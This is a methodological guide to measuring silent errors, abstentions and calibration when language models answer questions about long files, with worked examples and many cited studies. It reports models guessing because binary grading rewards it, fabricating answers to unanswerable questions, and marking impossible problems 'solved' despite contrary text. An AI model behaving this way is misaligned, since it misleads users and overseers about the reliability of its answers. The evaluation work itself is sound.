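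Pandey and colleagues also made the system decline to answer whenever the samples disagreed too much. On a set of 103 factual questions, the model alone gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the rule in place, it gave 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declined the other 74 questions. The rule prevented most of the silent errors, but it also removed almost half the right answers.

Ghosh and colleagues likewise found agreement the most informative of the three signals they compared. Measured by resolution, it separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence, at about ten times the cost. Agreement was less well calibrated, but the stated confidence scores were well calibrated after adjustment mainly because they stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

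Agreement between samples cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each question that a model got wrong, separated the errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied, and tested several signals on each group. The ranges cover four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions.

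| Signal | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Agreement was excellent at detecting errors that varied but no better than chance at detecting repeated errors. Every other signal also did worse on repeated errors, though the probes kept much of their advantage. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones but about as many repeated errors.

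Reasoning can make a model repeat the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, drawing eight answers per problem on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on the set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

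Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Partly for this reason, agreement remained a strong signal overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the 8B model on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.95 without reasoning. The overall AUROC can therefore be high even when there is a group of errors that agreement cannot detect.

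Contracts produce errors of this kind. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6-terra wrongly concluded that this duty covered a similar but unlisted name. The clause makes sense with the ordinary meaning of the word, so it gives no reason to doubt that reading.

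DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions about invented business vocabularies wrong without the definitions, and it repeated 93 of those errors in all ten further samples. For common words given a special meaning, the AUROC was 0.56 for agreement between samples and 0.46 for stated confidence. These models never saw the definition, but a model that overlooks one in a 300-page file may well behave the same way.

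A second model can sometimes help detect errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in all its samples, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time, and Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding another model's activations. But on the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with 29% expected by chance. Two models are likely to share an error if both lack the same definition, so a second model is most useful when it has the full text.

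### Three practical cases

With a closed model, available only through its developer's service, the tester should first record the hedges and abstentions in its ordinary replies, since these are what users see. Stated confidence costs little to add in a separate run, but the tester should check it against the agreement among about five sampled answers. If repeated sampling costs too much to do for every file, a random selection of questions at each length is enough. Token probabilities are worth saving if the service returns them. Any rule for withholding answers should run outside the model, with a threshold that the tester has set on other questions.

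With an open model, the tester can read all six signals. The probability of "True" is a sensible place to start because it needs no training data. A probe is worth training if the tester already has a good number of marked answers, but it should be tested on documents and lengths outside its training set, and it should beat simple predictors such as reply length and question difficulty. Repeated samples are still useful for finding errors that recur every time, which are the hardest for the other signals to catch.

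Someone who sees only the text, such as a manager who receives the model's answer in an email, has to judge the model's uncertainty from its wording. They should first check answers that contain a hedge or a note about missing information, but still check those that sound confident. For the notice period, the manager should ask for the clause and its page number, then read the clause in the lease along with any definitions it relies on.

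## Labelling each reply as correct, flagged or silently wrong

To count silent errors, a tester has to label every reply, and many studies use labels too coarse for this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers on hallucination, a common term for false output from a language model. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 had kept them apart in their own work.

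Five labels cover most replies: correct, correct but hedged, wrong and flagged, wrong and silent, and abstained. Two graders are more likely to agree if they work through the same questions in the same order:

1. Is there a usable reply? Empty replies, cut-off replies and refusals on policy grounds go into a separate category.
2. Does the reply answer the question? If it only reports that the model could not find or work out the answer, the label is "abstained". A claim that the file lacks the information counts as an answer.
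3. Does the answer match the answer key for that file?
4. Does the reply express doubt about that answer?

In the table below, the file always includes the lease for Unit 12. In the last column, a parking clause has replaced the lease's notice clause.

| Label | The lease requires six months | The lease has no notice clause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Six months." | "The lease for Unit 12 does not state a notice period." |
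| Correct but hedged | "Probably six months, but another lease says three." | "The lease does not seem to state a notice period, but I may have missed it." |
| Wrong and flagged | "Probably three months, but I am not sure which clause applies to Unit 12." | "Probably three months, as for Unit 21, but I found no clause for Unit 12." |
| Wrong and silent | "Three months," or "The lease for Unit 12 does not state a notice period." | "Three months." |
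| Abstained | "I could not find a notice period for Unit 12." (false abstention) | "I could not find a notice period for Unit 12." (appropriate) |

The same sentence about the lease can be correct for one file and a silent error for another, so graders need to know what each file contains. An abstention is a flagged limit only when the file has the answer. Hedged correct answers need their own label because a model that hedges every answer makes no silent errors, and only its hedges on correct answers show that it hedges whether or not it is right.

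### Replies that are hard to label

"The documents do not say" is a false claim if the lease states the period, but some grading instructions would treat it as an abstention, like "I could not find it". The grader in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of how models cope with imperfect search results, accepts any statement that the context lacks the answer. That is reasonable when the context does lack it, but a grader following the same instructions would also accept false claims of absence when the context contains the answer.

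A prompt can also make flagged and silently wrong replies impossible to tell apart. The prompt in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a test on long stories, tells models to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when information is missing. A model that failed to find a fact has no other way to abstain. "I could not find it" would be a better fixed reply. The prompt also forbids commentary, so a model cannot hedge a wrong answer.

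Whether a claim of absence is correct also depends on what the file covers. Suppose the employee asks whether any of the company's leases allows subletting, and none in the file does. "No" is correct if the file has all the leases, but a silent error if some are missing. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,500 pairs of invented cases. Both versions of a case had the same question and facts, but only one indicated that the records were complete for that question. Models from three families often answered "no" when the records were incomplete, especially if the text only implied this. Changing the prompt tended to reduce these errors but made models more likely to reply that they couldn't tell when the records were complete. The answer key should therefore note what each file covers.

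A disclaimer that the model attaches to every reply, such as "AI can make mistakes, so please check important information", doesn't count as a flag. Testers can search for sentences that recur across replies and tell graders to ignore them. Doubt about a different point doesn't count either. Suppose a reply says, "The notice period is three months, but I am not sure whether notice must be in writing." If the period is actually different, the reply is still silently wrong about it.

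A reply to a two-part question needs a label for each part. If the employee asks for the notice period and the address for the letter, and the model gives only the period, the missing address is a silent failure. If the model adds that it could not find the address, that part is an abstention. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to describe a person or thing and include three specific facts. It checked each fact separately, but it counted missing facts as incorrect and checked for abstention only at the level of the whole reply. A model therefore got no credit for admitting that it did not know one of the three. About 40% of the commercial models' replies had exactly one incorrect fact, and we can't tell how many of those failures were silent.

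Policy refusals belong in the separate category with cut-off replies, because a reply such as "I cannot give legal advice" does not show whether the model found the clause. Graders can identify policy refusals by recording the reason for each refusal, as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) does.

Many replies can be unusable. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 recent models on calculations about steel beams and spinning disks. Half of the problems were impossible because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk, so the model should have declined to give at least one of the values. Gemini 4 Argon declined 3 of the 20 impossible beam problems and accepted 2. The other 15 attempts ended without an answer, mostly because time ran out.

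A reply can also contradict itself. The models Yang and Wang tested had to report a status of "solved" or "cannot solve" along with their calculations. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together marked 74 impossible problems "solved". In 27 of these replies, all from the two Opus models, the text said the design was beyond its limit or gave a limit below the requested load or speed. An engineer who reads the text could notice the problem, but a program that reads only the status receives a silent error. The tester should decide who or what will use the reply, and grade only what that user would see.

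### Flags that name the problem

A useful flag identifies the specific limit. If the model replies "I found notice clauses for Units 12 and 21 and am not sure which applies," the employee has only two clauses to check. A reply of "I may be wrong" leaves all 300 pages to check.

Yang and Wang's supplement sorts the models' reasons for declining by whether they name the violation, such as a load above the collapse load, or cite only uncertainty. With the ordinary prompt, only 2 of 205 flags from eight models cited uncertainty alone. The researchers also gave these models a prompt that offered one point for a right answer, took away nine for a wrong one and told them to answer only if they were more than 90% confident. Adding up the eight models' flags under that prompt gives these totals:

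| Reason for declining | Impossible problems | Solvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Names a violation | 190 | 6 |
| Cites only uncertainty | 46 | 53 |
| Other | 18 | 5 |

When a model named a violation, the problem was impossible 97% of the time, compared with 46% when it cited only uncertainty. Half the problems were impossible, so flags that cited only uncertainty were no better than chance. Two models, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, produced 86 of those 99 flags, so the pattern may not hold for every model. The problems were also short, and the results may differ for flags about long files.

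A specific flag can still be false. All six mistaken claims of a violation came from Haiku 5.5. Similarly, a model might blame its failure on an illegible page when the page is clear. Graders should therefore record whether each flag names a limit and, if so, whether that limit is real.

### Asking the question again

A single reply does not reveal whether the model would have answered correctly if the tester had worded the question differently. Kim and colleagues re-ask each question in several variants: paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for randomness, none of which adds a hint. If a model fails the original question, the question gets one of three labels:

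- Semantic illusion: the model answers at least one variant correctly.
- Confabulation: the model never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty.
- Expressed uncertainty: the model never answers correctly, but it expresses uncertainty at least once.

Kim and colleagues count the first two as hallucinations. They applied the labels to general-knowledge questions without documents, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

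The labels depend on which variants the tester tries. Extra variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a new reply can't undo an earlier right answer. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set of 30. The labels depend even more on the instructions. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 36% of the failed questions were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain changed these shares to 4% and 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%.

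These labels describe how a model handles a question, so they can't replace labels for the replies that users receive. Suppose the model first answers "three months" without hedging, then answers one of ten paraphrases with "I don't know". If it never answers correctly, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, although the employee received a silent error. Conversely, if the first reply is "I don't know" and the model answers one paraphrase with "six months", the question counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore as a hallucination.

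Calling a semantic illusion "recoverable" is also generous, since the median question with this label got a right answer from only 17% of its variants with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Leases tend to use only a few notice periods, so some recoveries in the lease test would be lucky guesses. Testers who use this method should try the same variants at every context length, because files with more variants will otherwise seem to have more recoverable errors.

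### Programs, models and people as graders

Replies are easiest to grade when they have fixed fields for an answer, a status and a note of anything missing, because a program can read them. But the status may contradict the text, and the format can change what the model does. In Yang and Wang's beam problems, one status covered four values, so the model could not decline one invalid value without withholding three valid ones. Opus 5 declined 3 of 20 impossible problems in this format. It declined 10 when the instructions told it to decline if any value was invalid, and 14 when each value had its own status. Separate statuses had no consistent benefit on new problems, so it is safest to use one format throughout a comparison.

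String matching works on ordinary text but can easily mislabel replies. Suppose a parser labels a reply as an abstention if it contains "could not find", and otherwise takes the first time period in the reply as the answer. Suppose also that the lease for Unit 12 is in the file and requires six months.

| Reply | Right label | Parser's label |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not find a notice period for Unit 12." | Abstained | Abstained |
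| "Unit 21 has a three-month notice period, but I did not see one for Unit 12." | Abstained | Wrong and silent |
| "I could not find any exceptions, so the notice period is three months." | Wrong and silent | Abstained |
| "Unit 21 requires three months and Unit 12 requires six months." | Correct | Wrong and silent |

If a model abstains on 30 of 100 questions and the parser misses 12 of those abstentions, the tester records 12 silent errors that never happened. If the model words its abstentions less simply when the file is long, the parser will also miss more of them, and silent errors will falsely appear to increase with length.

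A strict parser is especially misleading when the model has not been told the expected wording. In one test in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026), a reply counted as an abstention only if it began with "ABSTAIN". Three GPT models that were not instructed to abstain scored 0% abstention and 100% hallucination on 100 questions with an empty context. Many of their replies were probably attempts to answer, since the questions were about general knowledge. But "I don't have enough information" would also have counted as a hallucination, so the scores don't show how often the models declined in their own words.

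Trained classifiers do better than phrase matching. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier agreed with human labels 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. These figures exclude the roughly 11% of replies on which the human annotators disagreed. Many of those were likely partial answers, which are also the hardest replies to label in a test of long files.

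General-purpose models can grade replies too, but they sometimes miss abstentions and sometimes label answers as abstentions. The grader in *AbstentionBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, found 83% of the abstentions that people had marked. The ones it missed would be counted as answers. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, the grader disagreed with the majority of three people on only 4 of 200 replies. In all four cases, it labeled the reply an abstention when the majority did not, a mistake that can hide silent errors.

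People should therefore check a sample of the labels, although human annotators also disagree sometimes. The three annotators in *AgentAbstain* were unanimous on 91.5% of replies. Agreement can also be high because the sample has no examples of a label. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the model grader agreed with people about hedges on all 77 replies that did not comply with a request, but neither had marked any hedges, so the perfect score is no evidence that the grader can recognise one.

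To audit the automatic grader, the tester needs a sample with enough replies of each label at every context length. Two people can grade the sample independently, without knowing the file's length or the automatic label, and then settle their disagreements. The tester should report the automatic grader's mistakes separately for each label and length. If the grader misses more abstentions in replies to long files than to short ones, the tester needs to fix the grading before comparing results between long and short files.

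## Computing the rates, with a worked example

Once every reply has a label, the tester can turn the counts into rates. The choice of rate matters, because two reasonable ones can move in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about notice periods, each in a file of 8,000 tokens that contains the answer, and then asks the same questions in files of 128,000 tokens. The invented results are:

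| Replies to 100 answerable questions | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged limit | 4 | 20 |
| Silent error | 6 | 20 |

The model flags 4 of its 10 failures (40%) in the short files and 20 of 40 (50%) in the long files. Silent errors rise from 6 to 20 per 100 questions, so an employee who trusts every unhedged answer goes wrong more than three times as often with the long files. A developer could still truthfully report that the model flags a larger share of its failures when the file is long.

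### Rates that need only the labels

Let N be the number of answerable questions, C the correct answers, S the silent errors, H the hedged wrong answers and A the false abstentions. All the flagged replies in the example are abstentions, so H is 0.

| Rate | Formula | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error rate | S / N | 6% | 20% | Whether people can act on answers without checking them |
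| Flagged share of failures | (A + H) / (A + H + S) | 40% | 50% | Whether the model's flags need more work |
| Coverage | (C + S + H) / N | 96% | 80% | How much work remains for people |
| Accuracy among answered questions | C / (C + S + H) | 93.8% | 75% | How far to trust an answer once the model gives one |
| False abstention rate | A / N | 4% | 20% | Whether to search again after "I could not find it" |

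The silent error rate is the failure rate times the share of failures without a flag. That is 10% × 0.6 = 6% for the short files and 40% × 0.5 = 20% for the long ones. The share of failures with a flag rose from 40% to 50%, but the silent error rate still rose because failures became four times as common. The flagged share is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the silent error rate.

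An employee can't use the flagged share directly, because it applies only to failures and the employee doesn't know which replies have failed. Accuracy among answered questions is more useful to someone who has received an answer. About one answer in 16 is wrong in the short files, and one in four is wrong in the long files.

Empty and cut-off replies should stay in N. If they are more common in long files, dropping them will make the model look better than it is.

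A model that falsely abstains might have given a wrong answer if it had tried. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, therefore counts false abstentions only on questions that the model answers correctly when all the passages it receives support the answer. A tester can similarly count only abstentions on the 90 questions the model got right in the short files. If 15 of the 20 abstentions in the long files are on those questions, the stricter rate is 15/90, or 17%. The other five are on questions the model failed even in the short files, so declining may have been the best it could do.

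The fabrication rate is the number of specific answers a model gives to unanswerable questions, divided by the number of unanswerable questions. Suppose the notice clause is missing from 100 short files and 100 long ones, and the model still names a notice period for 8 of the short files and 25 of the long ones. The fabrication rates are then 8% and 25%. This is the figure to check before using a model on files that may be incomplete.

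A tester who wants one overall figure has to weight the two kinds of question by how often each will come up in use. Suppose one question in ten concerns a missing clause and the model hedges none of its fabrications. In the long files, it would make 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5 silent errors per 100 questions. If half the questions concerned missing clauses, the figure would be 22.5.

### Rates that use confidence

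Suppose the tester also asks the model how confident it is in each answer, and users never see the number. In the short files, all 96 answers carry 95%. In the long files, the 80 answers fall into two groups:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 90% | 30 | 19 | 11 | 63.3% |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

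ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

The short files have only one group. Its accuracy is 90/96, or 0.9375, so the ECE is |0.9375 − 0.95| = 0.0125, which rounds to 0.013. For the long files, the ECE is (50/80) × |0.82 − 0.95| + (30/80) × |0.633 − 0.90| = 0.081 + 0.100 = 0.181.

ECE helps a manager decide whether to trust the stated confidence. In the short files, that confidence implies about 5 wrong answers among the 96, and there are 6. In the long files, it implies 5.5 wrong answers among the 80, but there are 20.

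ECE can depend on how the tester draws the groups. Many studies use ten groups of equal width, which would put 90% and 95% together. The ECE for the long files would still be 0.181, because the model is overconfident in both groups. If it had been overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, merging them would have cancelled part of the error. In a long conversation, the tester can also compute ECE separately for each turn.

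ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so readers can use that gap to quickly check published results. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 medical multiple-choice questions. For GPT-4o they report an average confidence of 0.909 and an accuracy of 0.784, a gap of 0.125, but an ECE of 0.119. The discrepancy is small, but it means their ECE values are best read as approximate.

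**AUROC** measures discrimination. To compute it, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

In the short files, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The long files have 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs. In 41 × 11 = 451 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 90%. Another 41 × 9 + 19 × 11 = 578 pairs are tied, and in the remaining 171 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (451 + 289) / 1,200 = 0.62.

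In the long files, the model's confidence is a much less accurate estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, but it is somewhat more useful for choosing which answers to check. If the company has time to check only 30 of the 80 answers, choosing those with 90% confidence would catch 11 of the 20 errors, while checking 30 at random would catch seven or eight on average. In the short files, the confidence scores don't help the company choose.

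**The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC)** is for systems that withhold their least confident answers. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident, computes the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these error rates:

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n, where rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident answers

A lower AURC is better. With tied answers in random order, the expected error rate in the long files is 18% for any cutoff within the first 50 answers, then rises to 25% when all 80 are included, which gives an AURC of 0.196. Confidence scores unrelated to correctness would give 0.25, and a perfect ranking would give 0.036. In the short files the error rate is 6.25% at every cutoff, so the AURC is 0.063.

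The model's AURC is worse in the long files, although its AUROC is better. AURC reflects both the ranking and the number of errors, and the extra errors outweigh the better ranking. AURC is therefore useful for choosing between systems before the company has set a cutoff. After that, the results at the cutoff are easier to interpret. For example, withholding every answer below 95% would reduce the silent errors in the long files from 20 to 9, but also the right answers from 60 to 41.

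Tahermazandarani and colleagues use a measure closer to the silent error rate, the Unsafe Confident Error Rate (UCER). It is the share of all questions on which the model gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence at or above a threshold τ:

UCER = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ / N

In the worked example, a threshold of 80% gives rates of 6% for the short files and 20% for the long ones. A threshold of 95% gives 6% and 9%, a much smaller increase. The tester should therefore set the threshold before seeing any results.

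UCER can also rank models differently from a count of wrong answers. In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in each medical question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose a wrong option 80.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. But with a threshold of 80%, GPT-5 had the lowest UCER, 18.6%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o, because it usually gave its guesses lower confidence. That lower confidence is useful if the software displays it or filters on it. A doctor who sees only the chosen option would see more wrong answers from GPT-5 than from any of the other four models.

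### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests report only the share of questions a model gets right, not these rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading encourages models to guess. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

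If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on tests that count only correct answers, even though the other model is more useful. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore tend to favour guessing.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model score each reply from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable reply with invented content. They doubt that adding another specialised test would help much while the main ones continue to reward guessing. Search tools and supplied documents don't remove the incentive, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the model fails to find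 the answer.

This proof concerns the best strategy for someone taking a test, and it is hard to dispute. It can't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such tests, which is an empirical question.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. With that penalty, answering beats declining exactly when the answer's probability of being right is above t. This is the same rule that Wang and colleagues used in RiskEval, but it starts from the threshold instead of the penalty. At t = 0.75, for example, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

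At t = 0.75, the model in the worked example scores 90 − 6 × 3 = 72 on the short files and 60 − 20 × 3 = 0 on the long ones. Its accuracy on the long-file questions it answered is exactly the 75% target, so it scores the same as a program that replied "I don't know" to every question.

The last column below shows how the long-file results would change if the model guessed on 20 questions instead of abstaining and got 5 right.

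| Target t | Cost of an error | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens, with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 90 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 72 | 0 | −40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 36 | −120 | −250 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the guesses would raise the score by five points, even though silent errors would increase from 20 to 35. With any other target in the table, guessing lowers the score.

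A tester can apply a penalty to replies already collected, as in this example, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that the model can decide how careful to be. The two methods measure slightly different things, because a model that wasn't told about the penalty might have abstained more often if it had been.

### What a single penalty leaves out

Some errors do more harm than others. If a lease requires three months' notice and the model's answer is six, the company sends its letter early and probably loses little. The opposite error costs it three months' rent. A test that uses one penalty for every error scores them the same. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user.

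The choice of penalty can also decide which model scores higher. A more cautious model might get 45 of the long-file questions right, get 5 wrong and decline 50. Under right-or-wrong grading it scores 45, against 60 for the model in the example. At t = 0.5 they tie at 40, and at t = 0.75 the cautious model leads 30 to 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that this conflict arises when the target is unstated, and that if each prompt states its target, a single model can adapt and score best at every target. But the models in RiskEval barely changed how often they abstained when the penalty changed. Until models adapt, a tester should report scores for several penalties, or publish the counts so that readers can apply their own.

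Hedged answers don't fit the scheme well. "It is probably three months, but I am not sure which clause applies" loses as many points as a flat "three months", although the employee is much more likely to check the hedged one. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as an improvement on having only right and wrong.

Tests with documents raise another problem, because an abstention earns nothing even if the answer is missing from the file. A correct "I could not find it" therefore scores the same as a false abstention. Since the tester knows which files lack the answer, the simplest fix is to award a point for abstaining on those files or to score them separately.

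### What "hallucination rate" means

The best-known published measure of guessing is the "hallucination rate" from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It comes from a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The formula is:

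Hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not get fully right. In the worked example, which has no partially correct answers, the rate is 6/10 = 60% for the short files and 20/40 = 50% for the long ones. The rate equals 100% minus the flagged share, so it improves from the short files to the long ones even though silent errors rise from 6 to 20.

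The share of all questions a model answered wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly. In the original results, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower accuracy of 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22% of the questions wrongly.

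More recent models still differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Even a model that knows very little can reach a very low rate by declining almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

The same test has an overall score that is easy to confuse with the hallucination rate. It subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. The penalty for an error is therefore one point, which corresponds to a target of t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

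The overall score also rewards knowledge, so the model that leads on it need not have the lowest hallucination rate. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, which imply a hallucination rate of just under 50%, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless calls Gemini 4 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its leading overall score of 54.

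Other measures are also called hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and that a version later that day gave 2%. Neither is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis. One of the two rates that Robertson and colleagues use in KGHaluBench divides false descriptions by the number of replies that are not abstentions. In the worked example, that gives 6/96 = 6.25% for the short files and 20/80 = 25% for the long ones. One "hallucination rate" therefore falls by ten points while another quadruples on the same replies, so published rates can't be compared without checking their denominators.

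AA-Omniscience also gives models no documents or tools, so it measures whether they recognise the limits of their memory. A model that flags uncertainty about facts it can't remember might still overlook a clause on page 200 of a document and answer without any warning, and only a test with files can show whether it does.

### Whether the change could be chance

A matched design uses the same questions at both lengths, so the tester can compare the two outcomes for each question. For outcomes with two values, such as silent error or not, the usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed. Suppose 4 questions have silent errors in both the short and long files, 2 only in the short file, and 16 only in the long file. If length made no difference, each of the 18 questions that changed would be equally likely to have its error in either file. The chance of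 a split at least this uneven would then be about 0.001, so length very probably mattered.

The size of the effect is less certain. Silent errors rose by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points.

On the medical questions with no right option, GPT-4o declined to choose 38.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36.8%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.603 for this pair, so the difference could easily be chance, even with 500 questions. For changes in stated confidence, they use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size and direction of the change on each question. A test of context length can apply it only to questions that the model answered in both files.

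Testing many pairs of lengths makes a false alarm more likely. Four lengths give six pairs, so the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues also use, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The next smallest has to be below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails.

A bootstrap can give an interval for the change in the flagged share of failures. McNemar's test doesn't work here because the model fails on different questions at each length. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's short-file and long-file results together. The tester then computes the change in the flagged share for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Setiawan uses paired bootstrap intervals to compare the same questions with different supporting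 passages. The method also works for ECE, AUROC and AURC. If the model answered each question several times, the tester should draw whole questions with all their replies, because replies to the same question are not independent.

In the worked example, the evidence for the apparent improvements is much weaker than the evidence for the rise in silent errors. The flagged share of 40% in the short files comes from only 10 failures, and its 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The 50% share in the long files has an interval of about 35% to 65%. The AUROC of 0.62 has an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.74, so the confidence scores may be no better than chance at picking out errors. Reliably detecting a rise in the flagged share from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 failures at each length. At the short files' failure rate of 10%, getting that many failures would take almost 4,000 short-file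 questions.

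## When the answer is not in the text

A model asked about a lease that isn't in the file should decline to answer, however long the file is. In most tests, though, models have invented answers more often when the text was longer. The increase ranges from less than one percentage point to more than 60, and a few models invented answers less often in longer files.

### Fabrication at three lengths

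In the largest test so far, Roig compared 35 open-weight models using 172 billion tokens. The models were all available by Christmas 2025 and range from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. The RIKER generator produced the documents, and the fabrication rates measure how often a model made up an answer to RIKER's questions about people, companies and details that the documents leave out.

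Roig tested every model at four temperatures. The rates below come from the temperature at which each model fabricated least, so they are best cases.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
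| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 53.9% | Not tested |

Of the 26 models that ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more in the longer files. The median change was an increase of about 4 points. All 11 models that ran at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, with a median increase of about 10 points.

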